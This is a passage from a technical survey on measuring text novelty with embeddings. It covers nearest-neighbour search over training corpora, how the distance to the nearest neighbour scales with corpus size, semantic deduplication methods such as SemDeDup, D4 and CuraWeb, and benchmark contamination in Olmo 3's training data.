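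The choice of embedding model also affects audits of language models. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test whether changing a prompt changes the answers. They sample several answers to a medical question, then several more after adding an instruction such as "Act as a comedian". They compute the cosines between embeddings within the first group and across the two groups, and test whether these two sets of cosines differ by more than chance. The method assumes that if people find two pairs of answers equally similar, the embeddings in each pair are equally far apart, which is a strict form of premise 1.

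Rauba and colleagues report that the p-values and effect sizes are generally sensitive to the embedding model, although they describe the effects of creative roles as consistent across models in their summary of the experiments. Both can be true if every embedding model shows that a role changes the answers, but the measured size of the change differs. Even a small difference could change whether a result near the threshold is significant. For GPT-4, the role of a conference reviewer had an effect size of 0.28 and was significant at the 1% level, while the role of a child had an effect size of 0.27 and was not significant even at 5%.

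Other uses of embeddings should tolerate a change of model better. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, sample many answers to one question and treat a wide spread among their embeddings as a sign that the model is making things up. They find a few extreme points that enclose the answers, and compute

score = (1/d) log(volume enclosed by the extreme points)

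where d is the dimension of the enclosed region. (A tiny constant added to the volume prevents a logarithm of zero.) Shifting all the vectors in this calculation by the same amount leaves the volume unchanged. Multiplying every distance by s multiplies the volume by s^d, which adds log s to the score of every question. Two embedding models that differ only in these respects will rank the questions in the same order.

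The models can still disagree about which answers lie close together. This is less likely with answers to a single question, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format, and so differ mostly in what they claim. A novelty score has to compare texts that differ in all these respects, so it depends on how much weight the embedding model gives to each. This is closer to the situation that Frank and Afli tested, and novelty scores are therefore likely to be sensitive to the choice of model.

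A score could stay the same when the embedding model changes and still be inaccurate. With GPT-4o mini, the spread of the answers detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.767 on trivia questions but only 0.609 on a set of medical questions. Phillips and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the spread is small in any embedding space.

### Four hard pairs

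Some pairs of texts show what an embedding model can miss.

"Take this tablet with food" and "Do not take this tablet with food" share nearly all their words but give opposite advice. Training a model only to match texts by topic does little to separate their embeddings. Training on contradictions helps, but it doesn't guarantee a large distance, because a classifier can recognise a contradiction from a small, consistent difference between two vectors. In a related example from Phillips and colleagues, the correct answer to a question was Indonesia, and the wrong answers "Brazil" and "Pakistan" were closer to it than answers such as "not specified" were. Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan are all countries, and this affected the distances more than the contradiction between the answers did.

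Suppose a training text asks how fast a train goes if it covers 120 kilometres in 2 hours, and a new text changes 2 to 3. Averaging the token vectors dilutes this change, and topic-based training does little to make the embedding model amplify it. Whether the two puzzles should be close depends on the target model. The new puzzle is familiar to a model that learned to divide distance by time but new to one that memorised "60 kilometres per hour", so no single distance can be right for both.

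The choice of embedding model makes a large measurable difference when texts are translated. Frank and Afli's overall score averages three groups of rewrites, including translation. Their figures with and without that group imply that translation alone lowered the scores of the 11 models tested on English data by about 16 points on average, and those of the four multilingual models among them by about 6. Translating each text into a different language usually lowered scores more than translating all of them into the same one. With Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small, the losses were 6.3 and 4.5 points, respectively.

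An English-only encoder could therefore make a routine question in Spanish look very new, even if the hospital's chatbot works well in Spanish. A multilingual encoder could place the same question next to its English equivalent, so the hospital would get no warning if the chatbot's Spanish were poor.

In one puzzle, a player guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess. In another, a brewer has a row of barrels in which every barrel after a certain point is spoiled, and wants to find the first bad one with as few tastings as possible. Repeatedly halving the range solves both. A model trained to match titles with articles would likely put the first puzzle near other games and the second near other texts about beer, so the distance between them would reflect their different subjects rather than their shared method.

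The first two pairs can make a text look more familiar than it is, and the last can make one look newer than it is. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### Checking a novelty result

A result that depends on one embedding model needs checking before anyone relies on it. The hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Collect pairs of questions whose relation is known. A hundred pairs should be close, such as a question and its paraphrase or translation. Another hundred should be far apart, such as two questions that differ only in the drug, the dose or a "not".
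2. For each embedding model, compute the AUROC with which distance tells the second kind of pair from the first. A model near or below 0.5 can't make the distinctions that the hospital needs.
3. Keep at least three models that learned from different data, for example an English encoder, a multilingual one and the chatbot's own hidden states.
4. Compute every new question's distance from the same reference set under each model, and convert it into a percentile among known questions left out of that set. A question at the 99th percentile is farther away than 99% of them. Percentiles are comparable between models even though the distances are not.
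5. Compare the rankings. If d_i is the difference between the ranks that two models give to question i, and n is the number of questions, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties.
6. Read the questions on which the models disagree most, to find out whether language, length, format or content is responsible.

The rank correlation can be high even if the models differ on which questions are most distant, and those are the ones the hospital would send to a doctor. It therefore helps to count the overlap among those questions too. If two models each flag 50 of 1,000 questions, they would share 2.5 on average if their rankings were unrelated. An overlap of 30 is far more than chance, but each model still flags 20 questions that the other does not.

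Agreement between models can also come from a shared mistake. Several English-only encoders might all rank Spanish questions as the newest. In tests by Cao and colleagues, six of eight models gave spam text messages smaller distances than ordinary ones more often than not, so comparing those six would have supported a reversed ranking. The hospital can catch this by adding questions it knows are new, keeping anything similar out of the reference set, and checking that the added questions rank near the top.

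## Measuring distance to a web-scale training corpus

The hospital can choose its own reference set of past questions, but the language model behind its chatbot was trained on far more text. Measuring a question's distance from all of that text means searching hundreds of millions of vectors. Many developers keep their training data private, so for their models the search has to use a substitute corpus.

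### An index of the Pile

The Pile is a collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, emails and computer code. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) embedded all 210 million text sequences in the Pile's training set. They used a version of RoBERTa that they had trained further on the Pile, and this further training proved important for the quality of the index. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, and together they take up 810 GB. Hardt and Sun split the vectors among 180 servers, each of which compares a query with every vector in its share. A search takes a little over a second.

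Researchers looked up 10,000 random texts from the Pile's validation set in an index of its training set. About 4% had a near-exact match, so text that developers hold out for testing isn't always new. The nearest neighbour was generally much closer than a random text would be, and the mean distance to it kept falling as the index grew.

Hardt and Sun tested whether the neighbours were useful by training language models on them. For each test text, they retrieved 50 neighbours and took one training step on each, starting with the closest. They then measured how well the model predicted the test text in bits per byte, which is closely related to perplexity and is lower when the model predicts better. They restored the model's original weights before the next test text. For GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, bits per byte fell from 1.07 to 0.85 over the whole Pile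 and from 1.95 to 0.51 on code from GitHub.

*Reproducibility Report* (Zhou, Lindqvist and Li, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours instead of 50. The table shows bits per byte after training on the neighbours as a share of the value before training. EuroParl is a collection of European Parliament proceedings in several languages.

| Model | Trained on the Pile? | EuroParl, original | EuroParl, repeat | GitHub, original | GitHub, repeat |
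|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 59% | 68% | 36% | 51% |
| GPT-2 Large | No | 59% | 65% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-Neo | Yes | 101% | 113% | 75% | 73% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to using fewer neighbours. They also mention indexing only one of the Pile's 30 files. If they searched only that file, the neighbours were also farther away, and the effects of number and distance can't be separated.

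GPT-Neo had already trained on the Pile, and the neighbours from EuroParl made it slightly worse. On code it still improved by about a quarter, so a model doesn't necessarily learn everything useful from a text it trains on. The gains for GPT-2 show that close neighbours have something in common with a text that helps to predict it, but this need not be meaning. With EuroParl, a neighbour might help just by being in the right language.

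### How distance depends on the size of the corpus

A nearest neighbour gets closer as a corpus grows, even if the new documents are of the same kind as the old ones. If the density stays constant, the density formula for nearest-neighbour distance makes the distance r to the nearest of N texts proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine gap, 1 − cos, equals r²/2. This gives

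gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

On a flat surface, where d = 2, increasing the number of points 100-fold brings the nearest one 10 times closer and shrinks r² by a factor of 100. In 20 dimensions, the same increase brings it only 1.26 times closer and shrinks r² by a factor of 1.58.

The relevant d is the effective dimension, which is usually far below the length of the vector. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated it from 10,000 Wikipedia texts by comparing each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only 1.035 times as far in 20 dimensions. The estimates ranged from 11 to 81 for vectors of up to 4,096 numbers. Changing the instruction given to one embedding model, SFR-Embedding-2, from clustering to search queries raised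 the estimate from 16 to 81.

Someone who can't search a whole corpus might search a random 1% of it. This divides N by 100, and the formula predicts that the gap grows by a factor of 100^(2/d). The table shows the effect on a text whose nearest neighbour in the full corpus has a cosine similarity of 0.90.

| Dimension, d | Growth of the gap | Cosine similarity in the 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
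| 20 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| 81 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 768 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

If embeddings varied in all 768 directions, searching a 1% sample would work almost as well as searching the full corpus. With an effective dimension of 20, a threshold of 0.87 would class the text as familiar in a search of the full corpus but as new in a search of the sample.

The effective dimension may also differ between parts of a corpus. In an experiment described in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), language models generated thousands of variations of a single medical text. The embeddings of the variations had an effective dimension of roughly 4 to 32 in a 768-dimensional space, depending on the generator and how random its output was. A single correction factor for the whole corpus is therefore only a rough guide.

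### Where the power law breaks down

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested the formula on about 190 million deduplicated documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They embedded every document with EmbeddingGemma, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, and computed the average gap between a document and its nearest neighbour in the sample. The gap followed a power law for samples of up to about a million documents. Above 10 million, it shrank much faster than the power law predicts.

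Repeating the measurement on Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, produced the same departure with samples about one-tenth the size. This suggests that the synthetic documents are less varied.

The formula assumes that documents are spread smoothly through the space, but many web pages restate one another. Kazdan and colleagues therefore distinguish a background neighbour, which is merely the closest of many unrelated documents, from a neighbour with the same meaning. If a corpus contains K equally common meanings, the probability that a document in a sample of N has at least one partner with the same meaning is about

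q = 1 − exp(−(N − 1)/K)

If K is 50 million, the probability of finding such a partner is 2% in a sample of 1 million, 18% in a sample of 10 million and 86% in a sample of 100 million. These partners hardly affect the average gap in small samples but dominate it in large ones. We can't tell from the measured curve whether they are independent accounts of the same thing or near-copies that deduplication missed.

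This makes the factor of 1.58 for a 1% sample too low for a large corpus. One percent of 190 million documents is 1.9 million, close to the size at which the power law starts to fail. A researcher who extrapolated from gaps measured within that sample would miss most of the faster decline at larger sizes and overestimate the gap in the full corpus.

For an individual text, the error can be much larger. If the corpus contains only one close match, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. About 400 of Hardt and Sun's 10,000 queries had a near-exact match. If each had only one, a search of 1% of the index would find about four of those 400 matches. A text would need 69 close matches in the corpus to have a 50% chance of at least one appearing in the sample.

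Kazdan and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to estimate K from the average similarity between nearest neighbours. Suppose background neighbours have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, partners with the same meaning average 0.95, and the average over a sample of 1 million documents is 0.83. Then q is 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, and K is about 4.5 million. The 0.95 figure is hard to obtain because it has to come from pairs already known to have the same meaning, such as translations.

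### When a document is a duplicate for a particular model

Kazdan and colleagues define a duplicate by its effect on the model that trains on it. The gradient of a document, g(x), is the list of changes in the model's error on that document per small change in each of its weights, and a training step moves the weights against it. Two documents whose gradients point the same way push the weights in the same direction. For a model in a given state, x and x′ are effective duplicates if

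cos(g(x), g(x′)) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. Two documents can therefore be duplicates for one model and not for another.

Researchers computed gradients for 1,000 documents and for altered versions of each. Some versions were translated into Chinese, French or German, and others had small changes, such as missing words or every other letter capitalised. In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no closer to its altered version's than to an unrelated English document's. Surface features such as language and capitalisation mattered more than content. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its altered version were consistently better aligned than those of unrelated documents. This alignment also increased during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps.

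A simple model shows what this would do to a corpus. Let ρ be the average cosine between the gradients of different documents with the same meaning, after subtracting the part that all documents share. If n documents cover K meanings evenly, they provide about as much independent training signal as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

documents with no repeated meanings. With 100 million documents and 50 million meanings, this is 83 million for a weak model with ρ = 0.1 and 38 million for a stronger one with ρ = 0.8. The same corpus is in effect smaller for the stronger model.

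The evidence that training on texts with the same meaning but different wording harms models is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of limited size. The smallest models did about as well as usual even with small pools, but larger ones had rapidly growing losses. The researchers used exact copies because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise reworded duplicates. They describe exact copies as a worst case.

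They also measured embedding distances and gradients in separate experiments, so they did not establish that documents close together in EmbeddingGemma's space have similar gradients. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) ranks FineWeb documents by their cosine similarity to the average embedding of 20,000 target documents, then measures how well the gradients of differently ranked groups align with the target's gradient. The alignment varied only from 0.209 to 0.239, which suggests that moderate differences in embedding distance reveal little about what a model would learn from a text. The two studies don't conflict, because similarity to an average finds documents on the same general subject rather than restatements of one document.

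### Choices in building the index

The vector of a long document may be far from the vector of a question that the document answers. Suppose a 40-page drug manual contains one paragraph about grapefruit juice. The vector of the whole manual reflects its general subject, but the vector of that paragraph could be very close to that of a patient's question about grapefruit. Dividing documents into chunks solves this problem, though the right chunk size depends on the purpose. *RARE* (2026) uses chunks of 512 tokens to measure how similar the passages in a corpus are, but much smaller units to measure how much of the information repeats.

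Chunking also increases N. If each document yields four chunks and d is 20, the formula predicts gaps smaller by a factor of 4^(0.1) ≈ 1.15, even without any better matches, so distances from a chunk index and a document index are not comparable.

Truncation takes less compute. Hardt and Sun cut every long sequence to the maximum length that their embedding model accepts, so a book's vector reflects only its opening. One of their checks suggests that an opening is often enough. They searched for neighbours using only the first half of each test text, or about the first thousand tokens of a long text such as a book, and measured predictions on the rest. For most sources, the results changed by less than 1%.

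Hardt and Sun used exact search, which requires about 215 billion multiplications per query. Approximate search is faster because it examines only the most promising part of the index. It can miss the nearest neighbour but can't return anything closer, so its errors always make a text look newer. Comparing the two methods on a few hundred queries would show how large these errors are.

Duplicates matter when k is greater than 1. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing duplicates within each crawl of the web, which can leave copies of a page from different crawls. *Zyda* (2024) reports many duplicate documents across the open datasets it combines. If ten copies of a page remain in an index, they can fill a list of the ten nearest neighbours, in which case the tenth neighbour is no more informative than the first.

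Finally, developers usually train a chat model on instructions and example conversations after pretraining it on general text. If the index omits this material, a request can look new just because web pages seldom take the form of requests. Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn from answers they generate themselves, which a published corpus may not include. The format of the query also matters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for programming problems from a benchmark. It joins each problem to its solution when comparing them with instruction data, but separates them when comparing them with pretraining data.

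Leaving part of the training data out of the index can increase the distance to the nearest neighbour but cannot reduce it. Any close match found in an incomplete index is therefore also in the full training data, but a text with no close match in the index may still have one in the missing part.

### Models with open and closed data

What a researcher can measure depends on what the developer has released.

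| Released | Distance in a separate embedding space | Distance in the model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and all training data | To the actual training data | To the actual training data |
| Weights only | To a stand-in | To a stand-in |
| Neither | To a stand-in | Not possible |

Few models belong in the first row. One is the model in *OLMo* (2024), whose developers also released its pretraining corpus, Dolma, and a tool for analysing it. Other models fall between the first two rows. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes one of these, Soofi S, whose pretraining data are mostly public but include a commercially licensed corpus. Soofi S satisfies a leading definition of open-source AI, which allows training data that developers document but cannot share. Public corpora can also become harder to obtain. Zhou and colleagues found that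 the Pile was no longer on its official website, so they used a copy hosted elsewhere.

A model's weights contain some information about its training data, but not enough to reconstruct it. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the weights of a fine-tuned model to select documents from a large corpus. Training on the selected documents sometimes produced a model nearly as good as the original. These documents may not be the ones the developers used, so a text's distance from them is only a proxy for its distance from the actual training data.

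*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) discusses further problems with closed models in detail. The provider may replace the model without changing its name, and the new version may have different training data. The chatbot may also search the web before answering, so a correct answer to a question far from the training data could come from a page it has just retrieved.

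Researchers can sometimes tell that a closed model trained on a particular document. The method in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) works only if the model has memorised the document. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) suggests treating well-known public sources from before a model's training cutoff, such as Wikipedia, as likely training data, although nobody outside the company can verify that the model trained on them. Neither approach gives the distance to the nearest training text, because finding that text requires searching the whole training corpus.

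### Testing an open corpus as a stand-in

An open corpus can lack text that the target model learned from. FineWeb consists of web pages, and its developers advise users to consider adding code and specialised sources. Some of the missing text may not be public. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised passages from non-public parts of books. The model did so with an AUROC of 0.82, though the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96. If GPT-4o did train on those passages, their distance from an open corpus would overstate how new they were to it.

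Open corpora also differ more than their shared origin on the web might suggest. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares several of them by exact text. Half of the unique documents in RedPajama come from C4, but the largest overlaps among three or more corpora cover less than 1% of any corpus involved. Exact comparison misses pages that differ only in formatting, so the overlap in content is probably larger. Even so, searching one corpus for a particular document can't replace searching another.

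A stand-in can also contain text that the target model never saw, which makes new text look familiar. The Pile, for example, would have been a reasonable stand-in for GPT-2's training data on web pages but a poor one on code, because GPT-2 had trained on similar web pages but not on the Pile's GitHub code. A new file of code would often have had close neighbours in the Pile and so would have looked familiar. Yet in Hardt and Sun's results, GPT-2 Large needed 1.95 bits per byte on the GitHub files, compared with 0.42 for GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile. GPT-Neo is nearly twice as large, but size can't explain most of the difference, since GPT-2 Large reached 0.51 after training on the files' neighbours in the Pile.

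A more direct test would use a model with open training data. Researchers could measure how far the same questions are from the real data and from a stand-in of equal size, then compare the two rankings separately for each kind of text, such as web text, code and medical questions. A good match would support using that stand-in for closed models only if their training data were similar to the open model's, which outsiders can't check.

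For the hospital, the safest stand-in is therefore a narrow one containing only text the chatbot's model almost certainly trained on, such as Wikipedia articles from well before its training cutoff. A question with a close match there is probably familiar to the model, but one without a match might be familiar too, because the model also trained on much other text.

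## Semantic duplicates: when two different texts count as the same

Anyone who searches a corpus for a close match has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Developers decide this when they clean training data, because training on a repeated text uses computation and teaches the model little. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, the standard method is MinHash, which estimates how many short sequences of words two documents share. It would not match "Take one tablet each morning" with "The dose is a single pill daily, before noon", because the two sentences have no words in common.

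Semantic duplicates are texts with equivalent content but different wording. Researchers have no agreed test for them. Some apply a threshold to cosine similarity, some ask a language model to judge each pair, and Kazdan and colleagues compare the model's training gradients. The number of duplicates found in a corpus therefore depends on the test.

### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. It has four steps:

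1. Compute an embedding for every text.
2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair. A pair counts as duplicates if its cosine is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses.
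4. From each group of duplicates, keep the text least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

Clustering makes the comparison practical. A corpus of 100 million texts has about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, which would take 58 days to compare at a billion comparisons a second. If k-means divides the corpus into 10,000 equal clusters, each cluster has 10,000 texts and about 5 × 10⁷ pairs. Comparing texts only within their clusters leaves 5 × 10¹¹ pairs in all, which takes about 8 minutes. The clustering itself compares 100 million texts with 10,000 centres in each round, so 20 rounds need 2 × 10¹³ comparisons and take about five and a half hours.

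SemDeDup misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimated how many it misses among 440 million images by also searching the 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup found 94.6% of the duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the images, and 89.0% at a looser threshold that kept 40%.

Abbas and colleagues chose the distance threshold ε based on how much data they wanted to keep, not on when two items mean the same. They adjusted it on a tenth of the clusters until the method kept about that much. On web text, a small ε removed placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name. A larger ε also removed different advertisements for Nike shoes, which share a subject but don't mean the same thing. Abbas and colleagues call such pairs semantically redundant rather than duplicates, but the method deletes both kinds.

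### Results on images and web text

SemDeDup compared images from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and ignored the captions. Half of the images had a duplicate with a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

Abbas and colleagues then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on what remained. With all the data, CLIP classified 68.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After SemDeDup deleted half of the data, accuracy was 68.3% and training took half as many steps. Deleting only 40% at random lowered accuracy to 66.1%.

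Abbas and colleagues also report that deleting 37% of the data improved average accuracy on 24 tasks, from 54.1% to 55.7%. This is weaker evidence, because about two fifths of the gain came from one task, reading handwritten digits. Accuracy on that task also rose considerably when they deleted a fifth of the data at random.

For text, they used C4, a collection of web pages whose developers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. As the embedding, they used the last token's hidden state in the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's language model OPT. They then trained new models of the same size on what remained and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token. Lower perplexity is better.

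| Share of C4 kept | Perplexity, random deletion | Perplexity, SemDeDup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 96% | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| 80% | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 95.1 | 70.2 |

Perplexity rises down the table partly because each model made one pass through its data, so less data also meant less training. SemDeDup beat random deletion throughout, but it only tied with a MinHash method that removed 3.9% of the documents and reached a perplexity of 47.3. Abbas and colleagues claim that SemDeDup matches this method while keeping only 80% of C4, but their figures are 49.0 for SemDeDup and 47.3 for MinHash. Models trained for several passes on the reduced data reached the original perplexity with 10% to 15% less computation. This reduction is modest compared with the one on LAION, as one would expect from a corpus with fewer repeats.

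### D4: deleting typical documents as well

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) adds a second deletion step to SemDeDup. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, removed near-copies with MinHash, and then used SemDeDup to keep 75% of the remaining documents. They clustered these again from scratch and deleted the most typical documents, those closest to the cluster centres. The new clustering matters because, in the first one, thousands of advertisements made from one template form dense clusters of their own and needlessly use up k-means centres.

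Their largest test compared two models with 6.7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One model trained on a random selection of text, and the other on the 25% of a larger pool that D4 kept. The D4 model reached the other model's final perplexity in about 20% fewer steps and ended with 2% higher average accuracy on 16 tasks. The shorter training saved about 4,300 GPU-hours, but computing the embeddings took 888.

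D4 also helped when data ran short. Two passes over text it selected worked slightly better than one pass over new, randomly chosen text. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, one pass over new, randomly chosen text gave a perplexity of 16.27 on text from outside the web crawls. Two passes over a random half of the data gave 16.39, and two passes over a half chosen by D4 gave 16.10.

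The second deletion removes typical documents even if nothing else in the corpus repeats them, so these gains can't be attributed to removing duplicates alone. It also made perplexity worse on held-out web pages, most of all on pages that had close neighbours in the training data and already had low perplexity. Tirumala and colleagues consider such pages a poor guide to general ability, since models that predicted them better tended to do slightly worse on other tasks. That is a fair defence for a general model, but a weaker one for a model whose users mostly write text like that found on the web.

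### Chains of near neighbours

If A has the same content as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same content as C. Cosine similarity above a threshold does not work this way. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.96, and so do B and C. Each pair is 16.3° apart, so A and C can be up to 32.5° apart, and their cosine can fall to

2 × 0.96² − 1 ≈ 0.84

This is the worst case, in which A and C lie on opposite sides of B. If they differ from B in unrelated ways, as is more likely with hundreds of dimensions, their cosine is about 0.96² ≈ 0.92. In a chain of ten unrelated steps, each with a cosine of 0.96, the two ends have a cosine of about 0.66.

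A leaflet that a hospital revises every year could form such a chain. Each edition is close to the one before it, but the tenth may give different advice from the first.

The table shows which texts three deletion rules keep from such a chain when the threshold is 0.95 and the cosine between A and C is 0.84.

| Order of processing | Delete a text if it is close to a kept text | Delete a text if it is close to any earlier text | Keep one text per chain |
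|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and C | A | A |
| A, C, B | A and C | A and C | A |
| B, A, C | B | B | B |

SemDeDup's published pseudocode follows the rule in the third column. It compares each text with every earlier text in the cluster, including those already marked for deletion. In the order A, B, C, it deletes C for being close to B, even though B is already marked for deletion and A, the only text left, is not close to C. If the software processed the ten leaflets in order of year, it could delete all but the first.

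The rule in the second column avoids this, since every text it deletes has a surviving neighbour above the threshold. It keeps more texts, and the result still depends on the order. SemDeDup starts with the text farthest from the cluster's centre. On LAION, Abbas and colleagues found that reversing or randomising the order changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but accuracy on common photographs would barely change if a few rare items were lost.

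### Useful text above the threshold

Useful text can also be lost without a chain, because two texts whose similarity is above the threshold may not be duplicates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, examined this problem while building a training corpus of 2 trillion tokens for Meituan, a Chinese technology company. They embedded web documents with EmbeddingGemma and estimated the share of apparent duplicates that were false in each band of cosine similarity.

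They then replaced the fixed threshold with a points rule. Each close neighbour adds points to a document's total, with more points for a higher cosine similarity. The software deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10.

| Cosine similarity | Points per neighbour | False duplicates, single pairs | False duplicates, points rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
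| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

A fixed threshold of 0.95, which Li and colleagues give as a typical choice, covers the first four rows. In each row, at least a third of the pairs were not duplicates. Specialised documents are especially likely to be mistaken for duplicates, because texts in one technical field share much of their vocabulary and so have similar embeddings.

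The points rule lowers the error in every band but has odd effects. It keeps both of two paraphrases that have no other close neighbours, because one neighbour contributes at most 8 points. It can still remove a page from a dense technical field if the page has six neighbours at 0.91, where most matches are false.

The semantic step removed about 1.55 billion documents, or 19.4% of those that MinHash had left. Even at the lowest error rate in the last column, 21.9%, about 340 million of these would not have been duplicates. It is less clear whether losing them harms a model. In the CuraWeb experiments, semantic deduplication gave better models than exact deduplication, but Li and colleagues do not report training one model with the points rule and another with a fixed threshold.

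In some cases, whether two texts count as duplicates also depends on what the corpus is for. Li and colleagues treat tax calculators for different places as redundant because the pages share a template and differ in a few figures. A model can learn the template from one of these pages, but it can't learn Ohio's tax rate from the page about Iowa.

Heavy deletion has so far done little damage in accuracy tests. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, collected about 21 million web documents on manufacturing to train RoBERTa further. MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of them. For SemDeDup they used MiniLM embeddings, 1,000 clusters and a distance threshold of 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.85 if distance means one minus the cosine. Training on the remaining documents took 33% less time. The average score rose from 82.45 to 82.63 on six tasks of finding technical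 terms, and from 84.85 to 85.03 on three classification tasks.

These gains are too small to matter much, but it is notable that removing four fifths of the documents did no harm. How much SemDeDup contributed is unclear, because Armingaud and Besançon give only the combined figure. Their source, FineWeb, can also contain copies of a page from different crawls, which MinHash alone would catch. The tests would also not detect the loss of the only page about some rare process.

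NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, an open toolkit for preparing training data, includes a version of SemDeDup that follows the same steps of embedding the texts, clustering them with k-means and comparing them within each cluster.

### Test problems in Olmo 3's training data

Duplicates also distort tests of a model. If its training data contain a reworded test problem, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can solve new ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* investigates this with Olmo 3, whose training data are public. It counts a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

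One test problem, for example, is to write a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data include the same function in another programming language. In a less obvious pair, the test problem is to find the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most. The matching training problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first task into the second. A model that has learned the second task still has to make this conversion to solve the first, so the criterion is somewhat generous.

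The researchers embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 GB of text. For each test problem, they retrieved the training texts with the highest cosine similarity. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each text as a duplicate or not, and a stronger version checked the ones it had labeled duplicates.

The study found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed but the algorithm was the same. Standard filters match shared wording, so they miss most of these. Together, the filters tested removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

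The study presents its counts as lower bounds, partly because the judge missed some true duplicates in a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs. But false duplicates could also inflate the counts. The judge examined up to 500 candidates per problem, 100 from each of five datasets. If it wrongly accepted just 0.3% of them, about 78% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. A check on 190 pairs is too small to rule out such a low error rate, though the second judge should have caught many mistakes. Counts based only on the closest match are less affected by this problem, and they were 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. Widespread duplication of MBPP is therefore well established, but the 75.9% figure for CodeForces is less certain.

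The share of pairs that were true duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity. It was below 1% for cosines under about 0.35, climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. Distance is thus a good way to find candidates, but 15% to 40% of the pairs above 0.8 were not duplicates.

In CuraWeb, by contrast, only 15% of pairs with cosines from 0.90 to 0.92 were duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models, texts and criteria.

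### Training on duplicates

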